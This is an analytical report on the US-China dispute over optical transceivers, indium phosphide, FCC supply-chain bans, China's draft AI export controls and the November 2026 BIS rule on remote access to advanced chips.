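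The damage from action against Coherent or Lumentum would be harder to contain. Beijing could disrupt Coherent's Chinese factories through inspections or a ban on dealings with local suppliers. But both companies sell already scarce lasers to Chinese module makers, so punishing them could stop production lines at Innolight before it seriously hurt American data centers.

### American chips in Chinese data centers

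China could also restrict what its own data centers buy, as it has done before. In May 2023, after a cybersecurity review, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. The South China Morning Post's *Envoy warns China will ‘definitely’ respond to US tech curbs* described this as a de facto ban. In November 2025, days after the Busan meeting, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

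Beijing could widen its ban to cover private data centers, or to cover American network equipment as well as AI chips. New orders would stop quickly, but replacing installed machines would take years. Nvidia and other American suppliers would lose sales, and Chinese AI companies would lose access to chips that domestic manufacturers can't yet match in performance or volume.

Washington's own restrictions on sales of the best chips also weaken the threat. Jun Zhang, an economic geographer at the University of Toronto, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that a fall in Chinese purchases of advanced products might be exactly what the US government wanted. Beijing has already used part of this option to promote its own chipmakers, so Washington would have little reason to change policy to avoid it.

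Any such ban would need an exception for parts that China re-exports. A ban on all Broadcom and Marvell chips would stop Chinese companies from making most of the transceivers Beijing was trying to defend.

### The parts China buys abroad

Chinese companies lead in assembling, testing and delivering optical modules, while American companies supply most of the signal processors and advanced EML lasers, according to *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？* (李, 2026). CTB with Zhou Zhou put Coherent and Lumentum's combined share of high-end indium phosphide optical chips above 80%. If Beijing cut off indium phosphide, Chinese module makers could therefore run short of lasers.

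This dependence also gives Washington an obvious reply. BIS could require licenses for sales of signal processors to Innolight and Eoptolink. That would hurt the United States too, because Broadcom and Marvell would lose major customers and American data centers would lose modules. But the requirement would hurt the Chinese companies wherever their factories were.

China's self-sufficiency varies greatly along the supply chain. China produced about 70% of the world's indium in 2024, but Japanese companies dominate the purification of indium to the 99.9999% grade that optical chips need. Chinese-owned wafer makers supply less than 10% of the world's indium phosphide wafers, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou, whose figure excludes AXT's Beijing plant. The evidence on finished optical chips is vaguer. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) described self-sufficiency as low for some advanced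 parts but gave no percentage.

Chinese companies are trying to close these gaps. Innolight has held a stake in Yuanjie, now its main supplier of CW lasers, since 2018. Accelink is investing 6.75 billion yuan in fast lasers and silicon optical chips. Shanghai Securities News' *向上游挺进 光模块产业“嬗变”* (2026) reported that optical chips had made up 40% to 50% of a module's cost and could exceed 70% in faster generations. Chinese assemblers therefore have a commercial reason to make more of their own chips, even without sanctions.

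Moving to silicon-based modules should help them, because these use CW lasers instead of the scarcer EMLs. But the modules still need signal processors, and most CW lasers still need indium phosphide. Progress on domestic chips has also disappointed investors. In October, TMTPost's *FCC阴影下，中国光芯片的生死竞速* (2026) described manufacturing difficulties, tight capacity and low yields that the market had underestimated.

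### What rare earths achieved in 2025

In 2023, several analysts doubted that China had much left to retaliate with after it acted against Micron and imposed its first export controls on metals. A Chinese semiconductor engineer told the South China Morning Post that "the countermeasures can only come from other industries", which proved a good forecast.

China put seven rare earths under licensing on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced worldwide tariffs. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. At talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more exports. In early July, Washington lifted the restrictions it had imposed in May on selling chip-design software to China.

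The software case is limited evidence of Chinese leverage, because Washington had imposed those restrictions during the same dispute and may have meant to trade them away. The October case is more persuasive. After China announced its wider controls, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then dropped the threat and suspended the affiliates rule in Busan. US officials had usually tried to keep security measures like this rule out of trade bargaining.

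Beijing's leverage over rare earths didn't stop every US technology restriction, however. The Commerce Department held back its planned restrictions in the following months, but the FCC banned new foreign drones, routers, robots and inverters. Beijing kept its rare-earth controls suspended throughout. It may have judged that none of those bans was worth risking the truce over, and it may see a ban limited to new transceivers the same way.

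### How long the leverage could last

A common argument against using such controls repeatedly is that each shortage makes customers look for other suppliers. Coherent is doubling its indium phosphide wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. LandMark signed a long-term supply contract with Sumitomo in April. Analysts told Chen and Mo that a new plant usually takes two to three years to start production, so the argument applies more to 2028 than to 2026.

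But buyers have also signed long contracts that tie them more closely to production in China. *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026) reports that Coherent agreed to prepay AXT $22.3 million for three years of wafer capacity. Lumentum has prepaid $43.5 million under an agreement that runs to the end of 2031. AXT said in May that export permits were its biggest challenge, but these companies need the material now and can't wait for every alternative plant.

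New wafer plants also wouldn't end the dependence on China for raw indium. Japanese purifiers get almost all of theirs from China, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Other countries can't easily open indium mines, because the metal is mostly a by-product of zinc and tin smelting. Beijing could extend its controls from wafers to indium, but that would hurt Japanese suppliers that China's own optical industry relies on.

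The controls have helped Chinese wafer makers attract investment. Yunnan Germanium's wafer shipments rose 74% in 2025, and it plans to raise capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. If those companies succeed, China could lose some influence over foreign buyers but gain protection against American retaliation.

Beijing's threat to withhold indium phosphide would be most useful while the FCC was still deciding on a transceiver ban, well before the ban did its main damage to Chinese sales. Reuters reported in November that US officials were considering a threshold of 3.2 terabits per second, and Morgan Stanley expected such modules to be widely installed only in 2029. By then, much of the new wafer capacity outside China should be running, which would weaken the threat.

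## August to September 2026: an FCC rule without transceivers, and a bill in Congress

An FCC rule on electronic components took effect on 8 September 2026 without restricting transceivers from Innolight or Eoptolink. China's threat can't explain the omission, because the FCC had adopted the rule on 22 July, 13 days before Reuters reported the draft ban. The draft ban was a separate measure that officials were still working on in mid-November, though some reports treated the FCC rule as an escape for the Chinese industry.

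### What the component rule covers

The FCC already refused to authorize new devices made by Huawei and some other companies on its Covered List, but another manufacturer could still put a Huawei chip in its own product. The FCC first proposed closing this gap in 2021. In October 2025 it barred new devices containing a listed company's modular transmitters, which are ready-made radio units. The July order extended the ban to other digital parts.

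The FCC's order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) calls these parts "logic-bearing hardware components". A part qualifies if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second (9 kilohertz), or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC chose 9 kilohertz because it is the lowest frequency the agency regulates. Casings, cables, simple resistors and plain battery cells don't count, but a battery management system probably does.

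An optical transceiver passes this test because its signal processor and microcontroller run on much faster clocks. The order mentions transceivers only when it summarizes comments from supporters of the ban: David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and Chris McGuire, the former Biden White House official.

The rule is also limited to parts made by companies that the Covered List identifies, such as Huawei and ZTE, and by their subsidiaries and affiliates. The FCC would have to reject a new switch containing a Huawei transceiver, whatever the switch's brand. It could still authorize the same switch with an Innolight or Eoptolink transceiver, because neither company is on the Covered List. Innolight is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that does not bring it under the rule.

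The FCC had considered a version that would have covered both companies. The Hudson Institute had suggested barring parts from any company owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would include practically every manufacturer in China. The FCC declined but left the question open for a later order. It cited a lack of supporting evidence and the "enormous practical challenges" described by commenters, including trade groups for the wireless, cable and drone industries.

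The FCC's reasoning shouldn't reassure transceiver makers. The agency didn't find that Innolight's products were safe, and it accepted that malicious logic could lie dormant in a part for years, which is also the most serious concern about transceivers.

### Why the headlines disagreed

On 10 August, Li (2026) warned of new compliance risks for transceivers in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*. Five weeks later, Lee and Cheng wrote in the same Taiwanese trade publication that Chinese transceivers had avoided the FCC's curbs. Both claims are about the same order, FCC 26-50, and both are partly right. The order covers transceivers as a type of part, but not the ones that Innolight and Eoptolink make.

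The second round of coverage probably came because the rule had just taken effect, which required no new decision about transceivers in September. The order set the rule to take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, and *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter, gives the effective date as 8 September.

On 14 September, 권, citing the South China Morning Post, linked the rule to the reported draft ban and said transceivers had been left out of the final version. The public draft released before the July vote, the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, already limited the ban to parts made by companies on the Covered List, so the omission does not show that the FCC removed transceivers after the August report.

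The draft ban would add a whole category of product to the list, as the FCC had done with drones and routers, so it would cover Innolight's new models even if the list never named Innolight. On 2 September, Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the FCC's older approach as based on who made a device and its newer one as based on where the device was made. The component rule follows the older approach, so it did not affect the draft ban.

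But listing only the category would leave a gap. The component rule doesn't apply to parts from companies whose products are on the list only because of where they were made. If Washington listed all foreign-produced transceivers without naming Innolight, the component rule wouldn't stop the FCC from authorizing a new American switch containing an Innolight module. Officials could close the gap by writing the transceiver entry to cover such switches too.

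Some groups wanted the FCC to go further. FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a comment filed on 7 August under the same title as the order, urged the FCC to reject devices with any component from a listed company or a listed product sector. The FCC had already proposed barring every component from a listed company, including software. According to Lerman Senter, it had also proposed requiring applicants to disclose who made each component and where. Officials could then see which new American devices contained Chinese modules, even if the modules remained legal.

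The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected to the wider proposals in September. CCIA (2026) estimated that the FCC's Covered List actions in 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopted its new proposals. No transceiver ban existed yet, so the cost of one would be in addition to these estimates.

### How the FCC loosened its bans

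On 20 August, 23 days after banning new foreign-produced power inverters, the FCC removed from the Covered List those that cannot work in parallel with the public electricity grid (FCC, 2026). The Department of War had sent it a new determination the day before. The department reasoned that a fault in one of these inverters would cause local damage that operators could usually manage.

The second exemption was for inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing. An inverter assembled in the United States could still fail the FCC's test for a domestic product because too many of its parts were foreign. The tax credit excludes products made with material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity", a category that includes many companies under Chinese control. The exemption therefore helped some American factories but did little for Chinese suppliers.

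The same notice also made the ban's coverage of wired connections more explicit. The original entry had mentioned Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and "similar" connections, and the new definition names Ethernet. The department said the original wording had always included wired connections.

The FCC has loosened other bans too. It extended the main exemptions for drones by a year, to 1 January 2028, and exempted foreign-made toy drones. Since May, because of parts shortages, it has also let some manufacturers make limited hardware changes to consumer routers it had already authorized. That waiver is the most useful precedent for transceivers. If a ban made them scarce, the FCC could let manufacturers replace parts in older models without treating the result as a new product.

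The inverter exemptions came 15 days after China's countermeasures, but there is little sign that the countermeasures led to them. The notice cites grid safety and American tax law as the reasons, and the tax exemption is hardly a concession to China. The narrower definition benefited all foreign manufacturers of small off-grid inverters, including Chinese ones.

These changes give Beijing a practical reason to wait before retaliating against a transceiver ban, because the first version might not last a month.

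### Xi's visit

Xi's state visit to the United States went ahead from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, none of which concerns optical transceivers, the FCC or the Covered List.

The main economic result was a reciprocal arrangement to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The presidents also endorsed the Board of Trade and extending the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur talks, where negotiators had prepared the Busan truce. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Other items concerned Iran, narcotics and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

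The trade negotiators had finished a round of talks in New York just before the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). They may have discussed the FCC there, or reached an understanding that neither side published. But if Beijing had won a public promise to drop the draft ban, its state news agency would have had strong reason to report it.

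### The Senate bill

Four senators introduced a bill against Chinese transceivers on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit. The sponsors were Republicans John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. The bill would bar the federal government from equipping its sensitive systems with transceivers made by Innolight or Eoptolink, according to *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The government would have five years to comply, and the secretaries of commerce and defense could add more companies.

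Supporters said Beijing could use the devices to disrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services. But the bill covers only government systems, so it wouldn't protect most of the data centers that provide those services. Its reach would depend heavily on whether "sensitive government systems" included commercial clouds that agencies rent. If so, Amazon and Microsoft might have to keep Chinese modules out of those facilities but could still use them elsewhere.

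| | Component rule | Draft ban | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New devices containing digital parts from companies on the Covered List | Imports of new transceiver models | Transceivers in sensitive federal systems |
| Effect on Innolight and Eoptolink | None unless the Covered List names them | Would shut their new models out of the US market | Would bar both by name from those systems |
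| Existing equipment | Authorized devices may stay on sale and in use | Authorized models could stay on sale, at least at first | The government would have five years to comply |
| Position in mid-November 2026 | In force since 8 September | Unpublished, but moving forward | Introduced, with no further step reported |

For Innolight, the bill partly overlaps with the Pentagon's purchasing restrictions, which apply to its products from June 2027. The bill would also cover civilian agencies and name Eoptolink. Because it names the companies, it avoids much of the argument over factories in Thailand.

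The bill had made no reported progress by 11 November, when another Reuters story, *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), mentioned only its introduction. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The draft ban also had support in the House, where the Republican-led Select Committee on China urged the FCC to "move forward" and said that a company on the Pentagon's list shouldn't be wiring American data centers.

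Chinese officials reacted little to either measure at the time. The embassy, Innolight and Eoptolink did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the bill, and Kwon's report on the component rule quoted no Chinese official.

### Did China's threat change American policy?

The component rule left out Innolight and Eoptolink because of its legal scope. The FCC had settled that scope before the embassy's threat, the cloud companies' lobbying over transceivers, and Xi's visit. Earlier objections from American industry did help persuade the FCC not to cover all Chinese parts. It is harder to explain why the draft ban remained unpublished.

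The best evidence points to pressure from American companies. On 13 August, nine days after the first Reuters report, the Information Technology Industry Council asked the FCC not to add transceivers to the list. Within weeks, Microsoft and several other companies met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council. Reuters, citing the research firm Cleanview, reported that Microsoft had 35 American data centers under construction and another 134 planned.

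The other companies at the meeting were Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), also a Reuters story. Executives said American companies might need up to a decade to comply. That estimate was probably pessimistic, since the executives had a strong interest in stopping the measure, but it matches the upper end of the equipment makers' estimates. Reuters reported that the lobbying had raised doubts about whether the ban would go ahead.

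One person told Reuters that the companies, as part of their lobbying, had warned of a Chinese ban on exports of indium phosphide. This is the clearest evidence that fear of Chinese retaliation reached the White House in connection with transceivers. But the warning was about a particular material that China already controlled, and officials learned nothing new about that risk from the embassy's vague threat.

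Officials may also have softened the plan. Under the 3.2-terabit threshold they were considering by November, cloud companies could keep buying new versions of the 800G and 1.6T modules they use now. Reuters noted that this could avoid antagonizing American companies and Beijing. The threshold would also give American manufacturers time to expand, so it makes sense even if officials gave little thought to China's reaction.

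The evidence that diplomacy delayed the ban is weaker. Officials had an obvious reason not to publish it just before Xi arrived. They still had reasons to wait afterward, because Trump and Xi intended to attend each other's summits in November and December and China's suspended mineral controls were due to take effect again. But neither November story quotes anyone saying the visit delayed the ban.

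The lack of a new ban by mid-November may also just reflect the FCC's usual pace. The router and robot bans came 127 days apart, and only 113 days had passed since the July bans when Reuters reported on 18 November that the transceiver measure was moving forward.

Three people told Reuters that the measure was advancing but that the administration could still shelve it. Reuters attributed some of the momentum to a scandal involving Nvidia and an alleged Chinese spy, which had strengthened calls for a tougher policy. A White House official declined to discuss the measure but said the FCC's recent actions had brought billions of dollars of investment and thousands of jobs to American manufacturing. If the administration considers the bans an economic success, it has less reason to drop them under Chinese pressure.

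The embassy's answers became slightly firmer as the ban seemed more likely. In the 11 November story, it said only that China would continue to safeguard its companies' lawful rights and interests. A week later, it told Washington to stop "smearing" Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions. It said China would "do what is necessary" to defend them but still named no countermeasure.

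## October to December 2026: AI export controls and the US rule on remote computing

In the fall of 2026 the conflict over AI infrastructure spread from Chinese parts in American data centers to both countries' exports of technology and computing power. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A month later the United States restricted the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures against the American rule but had apparently taken none by early December, and the draft ban on transceivers was still pending at that time.

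### China's draft controls on AI technology

China keeps a catalog of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision that would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

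The AI entries include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defense or core government work. It also covers methods for designing AI chips that are stacked or placed side by side in one package. The catalog governs know-how rather than finished goods, so it wouldn't restrict a shipment of optical transceivers.

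According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. A Chinese company would therefore need a license to put such a model in a customer's data center in Singapore, but not to run the model in China and send the customer only its answers. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) described this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access.

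Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers is also exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so a strict rule on model exports would have ended one of the main ways Chinese AI reaches foreign users.

The draft could still change, but since 16 October companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). This requirement applies until the final catalog takes effect. It gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad before they decide what to license.

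MOFCOM said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presented the revision as routine management of technology trade, not directed at any particular country. Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) spoke of protecting national security and core technologies while keeping the economy open. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the catalog needed updating because China, once mainly an importer of technology, now exported it too.

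None of these accounts links the draft to American restrictions on Chinese equipment. AsiaOne described it in the context of competition with Washington, but that is a much broader motive than retaliation for the FCC's bans. MOFCOM cited no American measures in October, although in August it had listed each one it was answering. Nearly half of the proposed entries are also unrelated to AI. The draft therefore shouldn't count as a response to the US draft ban or to any other FCC measure.

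An update described as routine can still have a strategic purpose. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing updated the same catalog to restrict exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale. The October draft could similarly help Beijing in later negotiations, whatever its original purpose.

### The accusation of copying

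On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models. American and Chinese officials had already discussed distillation in July, when the Chinese side reportedly defended it as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

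The accusation concerned distillation, which usually requires only a programming interface, a kind of access that China's October draft does not cover. It had no direct connection with transceivers, but it added to the pressure in Washington to limit what Chinese AI companies could obtain from the United States, and the existing controls had an obvious gap in that these companies could rent American chips abroad.

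### How the November rule works

The United States already required a license to send advanced AI chips to China, or to companies headquartered there, wherever they operated. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign data center owned by another company. On 16 November BIS released a rule to limit this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while BIS collected comments and could still change it. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

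BIS regulates the movement of goods, so the license applies to the chips rather than to the rental contract. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will give access to a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a place under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Hong Kong. A company headquartered elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS will judge applications case by case.

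"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS introduced this unit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to compare chips that calculate with numbers of different lengths. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. If the chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

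Nvidia's B200, for example, can perform about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

A data center could therefore give Chinese companies access to at most 333 B200s without a license, or 757 of the older H200s, which have about 15,832 TPP each. Even a fairly small cluster of 1,024 B200s has nearly 37 million TPP, about three times the threshold. A Chinese company could run a modest service abroad within the limit, but would have very little room to train a leading model there.

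An operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because it also applies to "linked data centers", which are connected so that they share work and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent 300 chips from each of several unrelated data centers. That would work well enough for answering users' questions but badly for training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

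The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Brazilian data center buys B200s for local customers and a year later rents 500 of them to a company in Beijing. The original seller did nothing wrong, but the data center now needs a license. Morrison Foerster adds that putting the chips inside a foreign-made server makes no difference, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

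The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS said these didn't pose the same security threat. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that the computing power must be used only for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply. Operators will therefore have to know what their customers are running, which may be hard to check because much the same chips can recommend videos or train a chatbot.

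### Existing operators and five countries

Data centers that were already above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule's wording requires them to have the license by that date, so an operator that applied in time could still miss the deadline if BIS was slow. Operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", which probably means they would have trouble buying more chips, not that they would have to switch off the ones they have. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains significant but contestable claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Operators who thought they had complied with the old rules may have to defend those deployments.

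A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion, meaning the illegal transfer of chips to China, higher than normal in these countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. Both would still have to observe the limit on Chinese customers.

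The Commerce Department can add countries to the five. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. The new license covers AI chips, not the signal processors inside transceivers, so it shouldn't interrupt production at Innolight's factories in Thailand.

Another change in the November rule could matter more to the Chinese optical industry over time. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory that makes or packages them can show otherwise, and the rule gives factories fewer ways to do so when the designer is in China or another country subject to license requirements. This may make it harder for Chinese companies to have signal processors they design made abroad on advanced production lines, which would keep them dependent on Broadcom and Marvell.

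The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers and set license requirements for advanced chips by tier. American companies and allied governments objected, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The repeal therefore changed little in practice, but it ended companies' uncertainty about which parts were still valid.

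One of the provisions that disappeared was an unused US export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The United States dropped it a month after China had proposed its own export controls on AI models. The United States chose to restrict chips, where it is strongest, while China's draft concentrates on technology because China has few advanced chips to withhold.

Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia spy scandal, which had also given the draft ban momentum.

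### Beijing answers on 17 November

Before the rule came out, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether restrictions like these would violate the trade truce. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied on 13 November that China opposed the abuse of export controls and that both sides should carry out what their presidents had agreed, according to the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney. Mao made no threat and didn't say whether the truce covered such restrictions.

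On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning an attempt to apply American law outside the United States. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also reported Guo's complaint that Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries. This differed from China's objection to the FCC's bans, which apply only to the American market. Guo's objection has some force, because the November rule restricts whom a Malaysian company may serve, but China's own rare-earth controls of October 2025 had a similar reach outside China.

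MOFCOM went further that evening. It said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and disrupted the semiconductor supply chain, and that it hoped Washington would return to consultation. If the United States insisted on going its own way, China would "take countermeasures" to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Chinese text uses *fanzhi*, the usual official word for retaliation. The ministry didn't specify the countermeasures.

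| Date | Who spoke | Subject | Condition | What China would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Embassy | Draft ban | An action causing "material harm" | "All necessary measures" |
| 5 August | MOFCOM | FCC and forced-labor measures | New US restrictions | Further countermeasures |
| 5 August | Foreign Ministry | Draft ban | None | Keep protecting its companies' rights |
| 17 November | Foreign Ministry | BIS rule | None | Necessary measures |
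| 17 November | MOFCOM | BIS rule | The US persists | Countermeasures |
| 18 November | Embassy | Draft ban | None | "Do what is necessary" |

Much as in August, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures while the diplomats used a looser phrase. The main difference is that MOFCOM's August threat came with five measures and its November threat came with none.

English translations make the diplomats' answers look more varied than they were. Guo promised "necessary steps" according to Xinhua, and promised to "do what is necessary" according to EconoTimes. Yicai's Chinese report of the briefing has a single stock phrase, which literally means "take necessary measures". The embassy was probably translating the same phrase when it told Reuters a day later that China would "do what is necessary" about the transceiver ban, so we can't infer much from its wording about whether Beijing had become more willing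 to retaliate over transceivers.

### Did countermeasures follow?

MOFCOM had apparently announced no countermeasure against the BIS rule by 5 December, 18 days after threatening to act if the United States persisted. That condition seemed to be met on 19 November, when the rule took effect. MOFCOM had acted faster earlier in the year, taking nine days in June and six in August.

On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of its mineral export ban, passing up an easy way to retaliate. China could still act later. The 90-day period for existing data centers gives it a reason to wait, since it won't know how strictly BIS will apply the rule until the agency starts deciding on licenses.

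Beijing could also retaliate quietly by slowing export licenses, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

### The Shenzhen summit

The timing of the rule made it awkward for Beijing to retaliate immediately, because doing so would have spoiled a meeting with Trump that Xi was hosting. Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, and met Xi the next day, just as the rule took effect. Xi broke with decades of protocol by welcoming Trump at the airport, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

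Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that officials in Beijing blamed the latest restrictions partly on divisions inside the American administration. This gave them reason to protect Xi's relationship with Trump, whom Garcia Herrero called "Xi's best option", and to negotiate with friendlier American officials. Her account explains China's restraint fairly well, but the officials behind the rule included senior members of the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write it, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

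The Shenzhen summit settled none of the main disputes over technology. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, and China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found no change in tariffs. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big disagreements that remained.

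After the talks, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account also mentioned more cooperation on AI. Neither point limits what the FCC or BIS can do. The two governments seem able to discuss military uses of AI even as they continue to fight over who may buy the equipment to run it.

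Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington would test the truce. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which gave both governments another reason to hold back for a few more weeks.

### The draft ban in early December

As of 5 December 2026, the FCC had apparently neither published nor shelved the draft ban on new Chinese transceivers. The latest direct evidence is from 18 November, when Reuters reported that the measure was advancing but not certain. Trump was in Shenzhen for the summit at the time, and no known outcome of the summit concerned transceivers.

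The FCC approved its ban on Chinese testing labs in late October, so a general pause in its measures against China can't explain the silence on transceivers.

A listing could still come with almost no warning before the end of 2026, the officials' original target.
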